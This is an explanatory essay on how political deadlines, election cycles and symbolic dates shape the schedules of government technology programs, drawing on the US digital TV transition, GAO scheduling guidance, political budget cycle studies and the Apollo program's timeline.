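# How election calendars and symbolic dates set the schedules of government technology programs

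## Political dates and how a technical program decides it is ready

A 2005 law required full-power television stations in the United States to stop analog broadcasting after February 17, 2009. Households with an older set and no cable or satellite service would then need a converter box to keep receiving those stations, so the law also created a $1.5 billion coupon program to help pay for the boxes, according to a notice from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran it. On January 5, 2009, six weeks before the deadline, NTIA announced that the program had reached its funding ceiling and that new requests would go on a waiting list. The list grew past 3 million, and Nielsen found that 5.8 million households had taken no steps to prepare as of the start of February, TV Technology reported in *Obama signs DTV delay*. Gomez, the acting assistant secretary in charge of NTIA, later testified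 that millions of Americans had been at risk of losing all their local broadcast signals on February 17.

Governments often fix in advance the date by which a technology must work. Sometimes they choose a date to suit the political calendar, such as one before an election or within a president's term, rather than estimating how long the work will take. This is a *political deadline*, and the best-known example is President Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s. A *statutory deadline* is a date in a law or binding rule, which managers cannot change on their own. A *symbolic date* is an anniversary, holiday or summit chosen as the date for a program milestone. These categories can overlap. For example, a president can announce an anniversary as a target, and Congress can write it into law a year later.

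### Who can move a date, and what it costs

Changing a date set by law takes another law, and for the switch to digital television that took about five weeks. President-elect Obama's transition team asked the leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees on January 8 to consider a postponement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* (2009). The House passed the bill in early February by 264 votes to 158, as Internet News reported in *Congress Signs Off on DTV Delay* (2009), and Obama signed it on February 11, six days before the switch. The central provision of the U.S. Congress's *DTV Delay Act* (2009) replaces "February 18, 2009" in the old law with "June 13, 2009". A separate law added $650 million for coupons.

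Even so, not all stations that had planned around the old date changed their plans when it was postponed. *Digital TV Transition Deadline Delay* (Jake, 2009), a blog post published on February 16, cited Federal Communications Commission figures showing that about 650 of the 1,800 full-power stations still planned to end analog broadcasts on February 17.

That case moved fast, with an incoming president who wanted the delay and a majority willing to vote for it. An agency running late on a statutory deadline usually has neither, and often misses the date. Mastrodimos (2023) puts the number of missed statutory deadlines at more than 1,400, and reports that a single set of 1984 amendments on hazardous waste gave the Environmental Protection Agency at least 44 of them. Scott Atherley's study, the basis for the R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015),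 found that over two decades agencies met fewer than half of Congress's deadlines for issuing rules, but almost 80 percent of the deadlines set by courts. Atherley blamed unrealistic dates and the lack of any consequence for missing them. Congress generally cannot sue a late agency, but other parties sometimes can, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. Judges disagree on how far that goes: some automatically order the agency to act once it has missed the date, while others treat the missed date as one factor among several (Sylvester, 2024).

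Congress still sets deadlines, partly because, according to Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), controlling when an agency acts is a way to control the agency, as much as appointments or budgets are.

R Street's figures concern written rules, though, and a late rule mostly leaves things as they were. Being late for the television date had more serious consequences, because stations would shut off their analog signals whether or not the coupons had reached anyone. It matters a great deal which kind of date a technology program faces, since a manager can quietly miss the first kind, while the second takes effect even if the program isn't ready.

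A date that a leader has announced is legally the easiest to move, because the leader only has to make another announcement or sign an amended executive order, but political opponents will call the change a failure. People below the leader have less freedom to move the date. According to Brookings' *Mega-Scale IT projects in the public sector*, most of the team behind HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, knew that the project was failing, but none of them could change the president's mandate to open it on October 1, 2013. So the person who can most easily move the date may be several layers of management away from the test results.

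Nobody can move an anniversary. A government can only detach the milestone from it, and then the anniversary passes without the achievement that was supposed to mark it. A comparable occasion may be decades away. A summit can be postponed, but only if the other governments agree. The end of a presidential term is harder still to move, since that would take a constitutional amendment, and if a program runs past it, a successor decides the program's fate and who gets the credit. The end of the budget year is more flexible than it looks, because Congress can pass a stopgap funding law or give a program money that stays available for several years. Otherwise, agencies can no longer commit one-year money to new work once the year ends.

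In the United States these dates are close together. Presidents take office on January 20 for a four-year term and can be elected only twice. Voters choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, so midterm elections fall halfway through each presidential term. The inauguration comes ten or eleven weeks after the November election. Until then the outgoing administration keeps its full legal powers, and it uses this period to issue what scholars call midnight regulations. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30, ending about five weeks before election day. A new president therefore arrives almost four months into a fiscal year that someone else planned, and the term contains only three complete fiscal years, which is a short time to develop a reactor or a spacecraft.

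Other systems keep other calendars. A British prime minister can call an election at any time within a five-year limit, so the government itself chooses part of the timetable. In China the Communist Party holds its national congress every five years and the state works to five-year plans, so a one-party state has target dates without having competitive elections. (Economists also look for political budget cycles, regular changes in spending, taxes or borrowing around elections.)

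### From requirements to a go/no-go decision

Engineers, by contrast, set a date by working out what they have to build and estimating how long it will take, and they revise the estimate as they learn more. NASA has documented its version of this process in unusual detail. It divides a spaceflight project into a concept study followed by six phases, lettered A to F (NASA, 2019). Most large technical programs go through similar phases under other names.

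The team first settles the requirements, which state what the system must do and under what conditions. It then produces a preliminary design and finishes developing any new technology the system needs. At the end of this phase (Phase B), NASA commits to a cost and a schedule. If the project will cost more than $250 million over its life, NASA makes that commitment to Congress and the White House budget office. NASA therefore doesn't formally promise a date until engineers have some idea of what they are building, but politicians can set a deadline before the requirements are settled.

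Phase C covers detailed design, hardware manufacturing and coding. In Phase D the team assembles the parts, which engineers call integration, and tests the whole system. Many of the parts have to work together for the first time, so faults that no component test could have revealed tend to appear here. Verification checks the system against its written requirements. Validation checks whether it does what its users need, and a system can meet every requirement and still fail validation. Crews and operators also rehearse in this phase. At a *readiness review*, the team then presents its evidence that the system is fit for use, after which someone with the authority makes the *go/no-go decision* to launch the system, switch it on or hold it back. Phases E and F cover operation and closeout.

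At NASA, a "key decision point" separates each phase of a project from the next, and a designated official decides there whether the project may proceed. The official can approve it outright or with conditions that the team must meet by an agreed time. A project that fails may fix its deficiencies and try again, or NASA may end it. The reviews that inform these decisions have entrance criteria (what the team must have finished before the review starts) and success criteria (what the review has to establish). The process is meant to advance a project on evidence that it is ready, rather than because a date has arrived.

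A NASA project can ask for a waiver from a requirement, combine two reviews, or adapt the suggested review criteria to its circumstances, which makes sense for a small satellite. NASA lists considerations that should limit this flexibility, including human spaceflight and "national significance." A project of great national significance may not get relief from the requirements, so on paper, politically prominent projects face a stricter process.

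Testing comes near the end of this sequence. If design runs three months late and the launch date doesn't change, the three months have to come out of the remaining work, which is mostly testing. Managers can also overlap the stages and start building before the design and testing are done, which engineers call concurrency.

### Schedule reserve

A schedule is a network of tasks, most of which have to wait for others. The *critical path* is the longest chain of dependent tasks, and it determines the earliest possible finish. A task off that path has *float*, which is the time it can slip without delaying the finish. These definitions come from *Ten Best Practices*, a summary of scheduling advice from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

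Adding up the critical path gives the date on which everything finishes if every estimate holds, which is optimistic. Suppose that integration needs components from five teams, each with an independent 90 percent chance of delivering on time. The chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so integration starts late about two times in five even though every team looks reliable. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) reports that these investments too frequently fail, exceed their budgets or fall behind schedule.

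*Schedule reserve* is the spare time that a plan holds against this. GAO's *Schedule Contingency* treats it as the gap between two dates: the planned date, on which the last task should finish, and the committed date, which the program has promised to others. To size the gap, analysts estimate how uncertain the tasks are, simulate the schedule, and read off the date that gives them the confidence they want. With a target of 80 percent:

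reserve = (date by which 80 percent of simulated runs finish) − (planned finish date)

If the tasks add up to a finish on March 1, but 80 percent of the simulated runs finish by June 1, the program needs three months of reserve and should promise June 1. Some organizations consider 80 percent too cautious and settle for 65 or 55. GAO notes that programs tend to finish late more than they finish early. The distribution therefore has a long tail on the late side, and the average finish falls after the 50th percentile, which makes a promise at the 55th percentile riskier than it sounds.

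GAO also prefers that the program manager hold the reserve in one block just before the finish. Each delay then visibly shrinks the block. Reserve scattered through the plan is harder to track and can encourage teams to work toward the late dates.

With a political deadline, the date is set first, and the reserve is whatever time remains after subtracting the planned work, which may be zero or negative. Planners are then strongly tempted to shorten their estimates until the work fits. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) describes this mistake, noting that planners often base the length of each task on the time available instead of on the effort, the people and their productivity.

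Planners can make the same error in scheduling software, where a "must finish on" setting fixes a task to a date whatever happens to the tasks before it. GAO discourages this, even when the customer has mandated the date. With the date fixed, the plan keeps showing it even as the work falls behind, and GAO complains that such plans start to "look more like calendars than schedules". Senior officials who see only the summary may not know that staff have fixed its key dates by hand and that the detailed schedules underneath are already late. GAO does allow the setting temporarily, to test whether a required date is realistic. A program with a political deadline therefore needs to track both the date it promised and the date it currently forecasts, and to report the difference.

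### Time, cost, scope and quality

When the forecast falls after the promised date, GAO's options for managers are to add resources, adjust the scope, or set a later finish. Project managers call this trade-off the iron triangle. *What is the Iron Triangle, and how has it changed?*, a review of 45 years of project management research, found that researchers consistently included time and cost but disagreed about what else belongs. Four terms describe the trade-off: time, cost, scope (how much the system does), and quality (how well and how reliably it does it). If the date is fixed and the work does not fit, cost has to rise, or scope or quality has to fall.

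A fixed date causes problems when it is earlier than the work allows. If the schedule has plenty of reserve, the date forces no sacrifice. A firm date can also stop people from adding features that nobody needs.

GAO observes that managers tend to respond to delays by adding resources or overtime. This helps when tasks can run in parallel, but does much less for tasks that must be done in sequence or that take a fixed amount of time. In GAO's example of building a house, workers cannot remove the forms from the basement walls until the concrete has cured, and a second crew will not make it cure faster. Similarly, extra resources will not shorten a test that has to run for a thousand hours, unless the program can afford several copies of the item being tested.

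Cutting scope is often the better choice, especially if the team has planned for it. NASA has its projects draw up "descope options" during the concept study, such as fewer instruments, a less ambitious mission or cheaper technology. It then archives these early lists without updating them, which seems a waste for any project whose date cannot move.

That leaves quality, which can drop without anyone deciding that it should, whereas more money needs a budget decision and a smaller scope usually needs an announcement. Somebody shortens a test, or moves a known fault to a list of things to fix after launch, and the program still reports that it is on time and within budget. Atkinson, in *Project management* (1999), objected to judging projects by these measures partly for this kind of reason. He argued that planners guess time and cost when they know least about the project, whereas quality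 emerges as the project goes along.

Congress delayed the television switch by four months and provided $650 million. It could judge the harm of keeping the original date because it knew how many households were on a waiting list. There is no such count for faults that a longer test would have caught.

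## Why leaders time public programs to elections

A leader choosing between a longer test and an earlier launch has to consider the election date as well as the engineers' advice. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in budgets, because governments publish their budgets but leaders rarely publish the launch dates they rejected.

### Short memories and hidden competence

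In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus described a government whose voters judge it mostly on the recent past. The government can stimulate the economy and lower unemployment for a while, but inflation rises later. It therefore does best to stimulate the economy shortly before an election and deal with the inflation afterwards. A boom in the first year of the term would win fewer votes, because by election day people would have half forgotten the new jobs and would be paying higher prices. In *Politics and Public Investment*, a summary of their research at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Gupta, Liu and Mulas-Granados (2015) count this among the earliest models of how elections affect economic decisions.

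Kenneth Rogoff's 1990 model answers the objection that voters who have lived through two or three pre-election booms should expect the inflation and stop rewarding the boom. The model assumes that voters understand what politicians are doing but lack full information. Its key assumption, as Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026) summarize it in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, is that voters have trouble observing a government's competence in real time. They notice taxes and current services right away but long-term investment much later.

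Suppose a competent government can turn 100 in taxes into services and investment worth 110, while an incompetent one gets only 90. If both deliver services worth 80, voters see the same taxes and services. The competent government invests 30 and the incompetent one 10, but nobody will notice the difference until after the election. The competent government can prove its competence beforehand by raising services to 95, which the incompetent one could not match even if it invested nothing. It wins the election, but the country loses 15 of investment. So the competent government is the one that distorts its budget, and voters understand why it does so.

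Rogoff's argument about budgets also applies to technology programs, because voters can see a launch but not the testing behind it. To them, six more months of testing look like six months of delay. A launch date is a weaker signal of competence, though. In the budget example, an incompetent government could not copy the competent one, but it can easily copy a launch date by skipping tests, and voters will find out only if something breaks before they vote.

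### A leader's choice of launch date

This example also uses made-up numbers. A system is ready to launch just before an election, with a 20 percent chance of failure. Six more months of testing would cut that chance to 5 percent but push the launch past the election. The leader values a success at 100 and a failure at −200, and counts only results that occur while in office.

launch before the election: 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 200 = 40

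launch six months later: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85

Waiting is worth 85 to the public and rushing is worth 40, so the public is better off by 45 if the leader waits. But the leader benefits from the 85 only if he is still in office, so it is worth 85*p* to him, where *p* is his chance of staying. He rushes if 40 is more than 85*p*, which happens when *p* is below about 47 percent. A leader with even odds would therefore wait, but being slightly behind in the polls would be enough to make him launch early.

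The leader in this example knows the failure rates and dislikes failure twice as much as he likes success. He still rushes because part of the benefit of testing would go to somebody else.

The calculation assumes that a failure shows at once. Many faults take longer to appear, which makes rushing more attractive. Suppose the launch always looks fine on election day and any failure comes out afterwards. The launch is worth the usual 40 if the leader wins, because he has to live with its faults, but 100 if he loses, because he leaves office with an apparent success and any failure falls to his successor. Launching early is now worth 40*p* + 100(1 − *p*), and the leader rushes whenever *p* is below about 69 percent, so a 60 percent favorite who would have waited in the first version now launches early.

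The launch may also change the leader's chance of re-election. Suppose a success adds 5 percentage points and a visible failure takes away 20. With a 20 percent failure rate, the expected effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, so an early launch doesn't improve the leader's chances on average. If failures stay hidden until after the vote, the leader gains 5 points either way.

Concern for legacy makes a leader more willing to wait. If he gives results after he leaves office a quarter of their full weight, the threshold in the first version falls from 47 percent to about 29 percent. If he gives them a weight of about 47 percent or more, he waits however bad his chances of staying in office are. A president in his final months who is certain to leave and cares nothing for legacy would launch at any failure rate below one in three.

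A leader who cares about his legacy has a reason to let testing finish only if he expects his successor to complete the tests, launch the program, and leave him some of the credit. If he expects the next government to cancel the program or take the credit, the same concern gives him a reason to hurry. Concern for legacy therefore protects testing only where programs usually survive a change of government.

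The example also leaves out how a delay harms the public. If people badly need the system, having it six months earlier might be worth more than the 45 that testing adds, and then the early date is best for everyone. The example also assumes that the leader has accurate failure rates, which was not true of HealthCare.gov.

### Evidence from budgets

If leaders think like this, it should show up in public money around elections. So many researchers have looked for such political budget cycles that others now study the studies. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, collected 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. The studies used different units, so he converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely elections and budgets move together after allowing for the other variables in the analysis:

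*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of observations minus the number of variables. A result that just passes the usual significance test, with a *t* of 2 and 1,600 degrees of freedom, gives an *r* of about 0.05.

The average for government spending in election years was also about 0.05. The average was −0.05 for revenue and −0.11 for the budget balance, which means larger deficits. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.10 is small. Squaring the spending figure shows that elections account for about a quarter of one percent of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained.

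The breakdown by type of spending fits poorly with Rogoff's theory, which centers on visible spending. Philips found the strongest effect in grants from one level of government to another, where it was more than double the overall effect. The effects on capital spending (roads and buildings) and current spending (salaries and subsidies) were each statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Averages of published work also tend to be too high, since a study that finds nothing is harder to publish. Researchers can check for this by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Without bias, the imprecise ones should scatter evenly around the same average. If they lean to one side, the disappointing results have probably stayed in a drawer. One standard correction fits a line:

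estimate = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × standard error

A *b*₁ clearly different from zero suggests bias, and *b*₀ is the estimated effect in a perfectly precise study. Philips ran tests of this kind and detected bias in the literature, but still found an election effect in all four parts of the budget he examined.

*Political Budget Cycles* (Cazals and Mandon, 2016) analyzed 1,331 usable estimates from 57 studies. It concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets to win re-election, but that scholars significantly exaggerate how much. Its sample differed from that of Philips, who accepted only peer-reviewed articles but included studies of a single country. Cazals and Mandon accepted working papers and required at least two countries. Both found a real but modest effect, and their agreement despite the different samples makes it more believable.

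Studies disagree about where election-driven fiscal cycles are largest. Philips found larger cycles in developing countries. *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies* (de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu, 2023) reports that the later, published version of the Cazals and Mandon analysis, which controls for publication bias, finds no such difference.

A newer study by Afonso and colleagues used quarterly data for the 27 members of the European Union from 2000 to 2024, comparing each country with itself over time and removing shocks that hit all of them at once. In the year before an election, primary spending (everything except interest on debt) rose by about 0.49 percentage points of GDP, which would be roughly €2.5 billion in a country with a GDP of €500 billion. Revenue did not change significantly. Spending rose only around regular elections, not early ones.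 This suggests deliberate timing, because a government can plan its budget only around an election it expects.

Leaders who are unlikely to lose do something similar. De Haan and colleagues found that in 104 emerging and developing economies between 1993 and 2022, primary deficits rose by 0.6 percentage points of GDP around elections, in democracies and non-democracies alike. In the example above, a leader who is certain to stay should always wait. But an autocrat may want to win by a wide margin to show that the regime is strong, so he too has a reason to prepare for the election.

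Leaders have a reason to time programs to elections if they believe it wins votes, but it is unclear whether it does. Cazals and Mandon list studies of the United States, Israel and Colombia in which incumbents who spent more before elections were less likely to stay in office, and studies of Brazil and Argentina that found the opposite. Manipulating spending before elections seems to work better where voters are less informed.

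### Public investment slows as elections approach

Of the budget studies, the IMF work is the most relevant to large programs because it looks at construction. Gupta and colleagues studied 80 democracies from 1975 to 2012, using actual polling dates to measure the time to each election. They found that public investment speeds up between four and two years before an election and then slows. Each year closer to the vote lowers growth in public investment, relative to GDP, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. In the last 12 months investment shrinks, while spending on current consumption rises slightly.

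One proposed explanation is that politicians start projects early in the term to inaugurate them before the next election, and later turn to wage increases, tax cuts and cash transfers. If so, the electoral calendar shapes a program from the start, and a project that isn't begun early may have to wait for the next term.

In advanced economies, investment growth peaks later in the term and the slowdown is milder. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to stronger procedures for planning public investment and to voters who punish manipulation. In Europe, however, Afonso and colleagues found that investment rose before elections, by about 0.09 percentage points of GDP. That result is significant only at the weakest conventional level, and it disappears when they compare each quarter with the previous one instead of with the same quarter a year earlier. It is therefore uncertain whether public investment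 rises or falls before elections in rich countries, and the clear slowdown is mainly in poorer ones.

Long programs are less sensitive to the election calendar. Among 264 sustained investment booms in the same 80 countries, the government's ideology and the number of parties in it explained the size of the boom better than elections did.

### Completions and contract awards

Budget data show when governments spend money, but voters see openings and announcements. A few studies have followed individual projects instead of budgets. *Election Cycles in European Public Procurement* (Havlik, Heinemann and Nover, 2021) uses the EU's public database of government contracts to track the dates of calls for bids, contract awards and project completions. It covers national authorities from 2008 to 2018, a period with 81 parliamentary elections.

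In the 12 months before a parliamentary election, governments published about 8 percent more calls for bids than at other times. The number and total value of the contracts they awarded were both about 13 percent higher. Awards rose above their normal level about 15 months before the election, fell below it soon after the vote, and took about seven months to recover.

Part of this pattern could have an innocent cause, since a new government needs time to organize itself and procurement would dip after an election even without manipulation. Havlik and colleagues reply that this would produce only a dip, whereas awards also climb in the year or two before an election. Their results for the number of contracts hold up better than those for value, which lose significance under a simpler statistical method. The database also covers countries unevenly. By one estimate they cite, Germany publishes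 less than a tenth of its procurement volume there, so the study provides little evidence about Germany.

Completions barely increased. The increase was not statistically significant in monthly data. In quarterly data, completions rose about 6 percent in number and 16 percent in value, but the margin of error was still wide. Few records in the database include a completion date.

Two earlier studies, summarized by Havlik and colleagues, found links between project completions and elections. In French municipalities, public works contracts were more likely to end before an election if the mayor was running again than if the mayor was not. The comparison is useful because the towns share an election date and differ in whether the mayor has a personal stake in it. In Sub-Saharan Africa, a study of World Bank-funded development projects found that voters rewarded national governments for completing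 visible projects before an election.

The project studies and the budget studies measure money, contracts and dates, but not the quality or safety of what governments open. A French mayor can get a school finished before the vote by planning well or by skipping the last inspections, and the contract's end date looks the same either way. The example of the leader depends on failure rates of 20 and 5 percent, but this literature doesn't estimate such rates, and finding out whether deadlines make products worse takes a different kind of study. Most of the contracts are also for ordinary things such as roads, school buildings and office equipment. Builders know how to make these, so finishing one a few months early probably reduces quality less than it would for a new type of reactor.

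Spending on investment can fall just as project openings and contract awards bunch together. This happens because governments pay for a project mostly while the work is under way, rather than at the signing or opening. The table shows two invented projects, each costing 100, over a four-year term.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (election) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 15 | 45 | 30 | 10, and it opens |
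| Second project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, and the government signs the contract |
| Total spending | 15 | 45 | 30 | 15 |

In the election year, spending is a third of its peak, but the government can announce an opening and a signing. The remaining 95 for the second project is due after the vote, possibly under another government.

In *Political Budget Cycles in European Public Procurement*, an earlier version of the same research, Havlik (2020) calls a contract award a "credible election promise". At that point the government has legally committed the money but has not yet spent it. The award also names a winning firm, whose employees vote. A call for bids names no winner and commits no money, since the government can still withdraw it.

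A leader also controls the date of a signing much better than the date of a completion, because a contract can be signed once the tender is finished, while completion requires everything in the project to have worked. Large projects run into delays that nobody can foresee years in advance, and an opening that slips to a month after the election does little to help the campaign. Unproven technology is even less predictable, so a cautious leader would award the contract before the election and leave the launch date open. Even conventional buildings can finish years late. Havlik's extreme example is Berlin's new airport, which was delayed by nine years, longer than two full terms of the German parliament.

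## Apollo's end-of-decade date and the money behind it

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely "before this decade is out". The deadline was risky because nobody had built the technology, and the United States had flown only one astronaut, for 15 minutes. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on July 20, 1969, a little over five months before the decade ended, and people have cited Apollo ever since as proof that a public date can make a program work.

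In this argument, the date was a *commitment device*, something that makes a decision harder to reverse. Apollo needed money for eight years, but Congress grants it a year at a time. James Webb, the head of NASA, wanted a longer commitment, but Vice President Johnson told him at a meeting in early May 1961 that he could not have one. A president can't bind Congress by naming a date in public, but he can make any later retreat look like a defeat.

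### How 1967 became the end of the decade

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12, 1961. Eight days later Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Johnson whether any space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The answers to that memorandum led to the end-of-decade date.

NASA already had estimates of when it could land astronauts on the Moon. *Project Apollo*, Seamans's (2005) account of his years as NASA's general manager, describes a study group that started work two weeks before Kennedy took office. The group expected a landing in 1968 or 1969 if spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit, and in 1970 or 1971 if NASA had to build a giant rocket called Nova. In March 1961 NASA told Kennedy that more money would bring the landing forward from 1973 to 1970. He approved extra money for rockets but not for the new spacecraft.

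After Gagarin's flight the estimates became more ambitious. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun pointed out that the Soviet Union could already put a small laboratory in orbit, but that a moon landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as its best one. Neither side had such a rocket, so the Soviet lead mattered much less. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), he thought a crash program could land a crew in 1967 or 1968. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that 1966 or 1967 was conceivable "with a strong effort". NASA's deputy head, Dryden, wrote in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that under the Eisenhower administration's plan the landing would come between 1970 and 1975, and the space program would cost $22.3 billion over ten years. Aiming for 1967 raised the cost to $33.7 billion, mostly because NASA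 would have to pay for the work in a shorter time.

The year 1967 also mattered politically because it was the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Two days after Gagarin's flight, Congressman David King told Seamans at a hearing that the Russians were aiming for that year and asked whether the United States could match it. Seamans answered that the goal "may very well be achievable", then worried that he had got ahead of the president. *The NASA Position*, a NASA history, cites evidence that American leaders picked 1967 because they expected a Soviet spectacular for the anniversary, so the anniversary probably determined the first American target date.

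The draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967. Webb saw it a few days before the speech and telephoned the speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, to object that the date was too bold a promise. They compromised on "within the decade," which gave NASA two more years. It also moved the deadline past any term Kennedy could serve, since he would have left office in January 1969 even if re-elected. The leader in the earlier example, who values only results achieved while he is in office, would have insisted on 1967.

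NASA kept late 1967 as its internal target. Dryden explained the reasoning to Kennedy in November 1962, according to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*. Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space, was planned to take 18 to 24 months but took 39, because of a structural problem in its rocket and an unforeseen guidance failure. NASA therefore didn't want to promise 1967 publicly, but it scheduled the work as tightly as it could to keep the pressure on. The gap of about two years between the internal target and the publicly promised date served as schedule reserve.

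### Money

The White House budget office's historical tables show how fast NASA's spending grew and how early it peaked.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending ($ billions) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
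| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |

*Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, another NASA history, gives a higher share of the federal budget, 5.3 percent in 1965, probably because older budget accounts left out trust funds such as Social Security. It also reports that NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and that the number of contractor employees rose about tenfold to 376,700 in 1965. Seamans writes that Apollo, at its peak, took 32 percent of the federal research and development budget.

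Webb had asked for much more than his engineers thought they needed. According to a NASA symposium paper quoted in The Strategist, the estimators arrived at about $7 billion, managers padded it to between $10 billion and $12 billion, and Webb crossed that out and wrote $20 billion. The website *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* relays a different version from Piers Bizony's book about Webb, in which the estimate goes from $10 billion to $13 billion to more than $20 billion, and Webb calls the last step an "administrator's discount". The details may have been embellished, but both versions end near the same figure. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the final cost at $25.8 billion (about $309 billion in 2025 dollars), of which $20.6 billion went directly on the project and the rest on facilities, salaries and overhead. If the first estimate was $7 billion,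 direct costs were almost three times as high, consistent with Dryden's remark to Kennedy that practically every NASA program had grown two- to threefold.

Webb then used the date to defend Apollo's funding, repeatedly telling congressional committees that even a small cut would lose the chance of a landing within the decade. Few voters notice when a cut delays results from an ordinary research program, but a cut to a program with a public date could cause a failure that everyone would see, and Webb could name the committee responsible. He was exaggerating, because he had two years and several billion dollars to spare. In 1963 a House committee cut $474 million from NASA's $5.7 billion request, as Time's *Space Still Moonward Bound* reported, and the program still met its date.

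The November 1962 meeting was about whether to speed up Apollo. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted more than $400 million extra that year. Webb had priced the options in a letter to Kennedy three weeks earlier. Keeping the late 1967 landing date would cost $3.7 billion in fiscal 1963 and $6.2 billion in 1964. Landing in late 1966 would cost $4.6 billion and $7.0 billion, or $1.7 billion more over the two years. Webb doubted that the smaller sum Holmes wanted would bring the landing forward much. Seamans added that a crash program that ran into trouble could take longer to fix than a better-paced one.

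Kennedy wanted Webb to accept that the landing was the agency's top priority, but Webb kept arguing for a broader program. Kennedy told him that beating the Soviet Union was the only justification for spending on this scale, "because I'm not that interested in space". Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* interprets the remark as mainly about space science, which the preceding exchange supports. Kennedy neither added money nor sped up the schedule. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* recounts that he twice sought a way out of the race by proposing a joint Moon mission, first to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ten days after announcing the goal, and again at the United Nations in September 1963. Neither attempt succeeded. After his assassination, Webb could present the landing as a tribute to him, and others were less free to abandon the goal than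 Kennedy had been.

### A smaller lander and fewer test flights

NASA had a deadline and funding but still had to decide how to get to the Moon. A spacecraft that lands and then flies straight home has to take its return fuel and heat shield down to the surface and lift them off again. That extra weight would have required the Nova rocket, which the early study group thought would add a year or two. A second option, which one NASA committee strongly recommended in June 1961, was to launch the spacecraft and its fuel on separate rockets and join them in Earth orbit.

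John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, kept pressing for a third method, lunar orbit rendezvous. The main ship stays in orbit around the Moon with everything needed for the trip home, while a light lander takes two astronauts down to the surface and back. One Saturn V rocket could launch the whole mission. The drawback was that the lander had to find and rejoin the main ship a quarter of a million miles from Earth, when no American had yet docked two spacecraft. Seamans agreed to reopen the question. Von Braun, whose team had favored joining spacecraft in Earth orbit, accepted Houbolt's method in June 1962, partly because he thought it gave the best chance of meeting the deadline. NASA adopted it that summer over the objections of Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

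Even so, the program fell behind. George Mueller, who replaced Holmes in 1963, ordered a review and concluded that at the existing pace the first landing might not come until 1971. If Apollo's internal schedule, which ran from May 1961 to October 1967, had slipped in the same proportion as Mercury's 24-month schedule, the landing would have come in the fall of 1971.

Holmes had wanted more money for this problem. Mueller instead ordered "all-up" testing, in which every stage is live on the first flight. Rocket engineers normally flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top, then added live upper stages one at a time on later flights. Mueller cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, and NASA flew only two before putting people on board. He also canceled the crewed flights planned for the smaller Saturn I.

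Testing all of a rocket's stages together from the first flight, known as all-up testing, can save flights. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three stages has a 90 percent chance of working on any flight. The whole rocket then works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 percent of the time, so NASA would need 1/0.73, or about 1.4 all-up flights on average, to get one complete success. Adding a stage at a time and repeating each step until it works would take an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.81 + 1/0.73, or about 3.7 flights. But in all-up testing, a first-stage failure destroys two good upper stages before they have produced any data, and engineers may struggle to tell which of several new parts caused a fault. NASA accepted the risk partly because it tested the stages heavily on the ground.

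The first Saturn V flew successfully on November 9, 1967, with all stages live. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit. Under the old plan, NASA would have made several more test flights before risking a crew.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad, less than four weeks before they were due to fly the first crewed Apollo mission. A fire broke out in the sealed cabin and killed them. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inward, and the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out.

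President Johnson let NASA investigate the accident itself, and its review board reported in April. The board thought an electrical fault in the wiring had most likely started the fire, but it couldn't identify the exact spot. It found problems with the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control, including poorly installed wiring and leaking joints in the cooling system. It also found that those responsible for the test had not classed it as hazardous, because the rocket was unfueled, so rescuers were not prepared for a fire.

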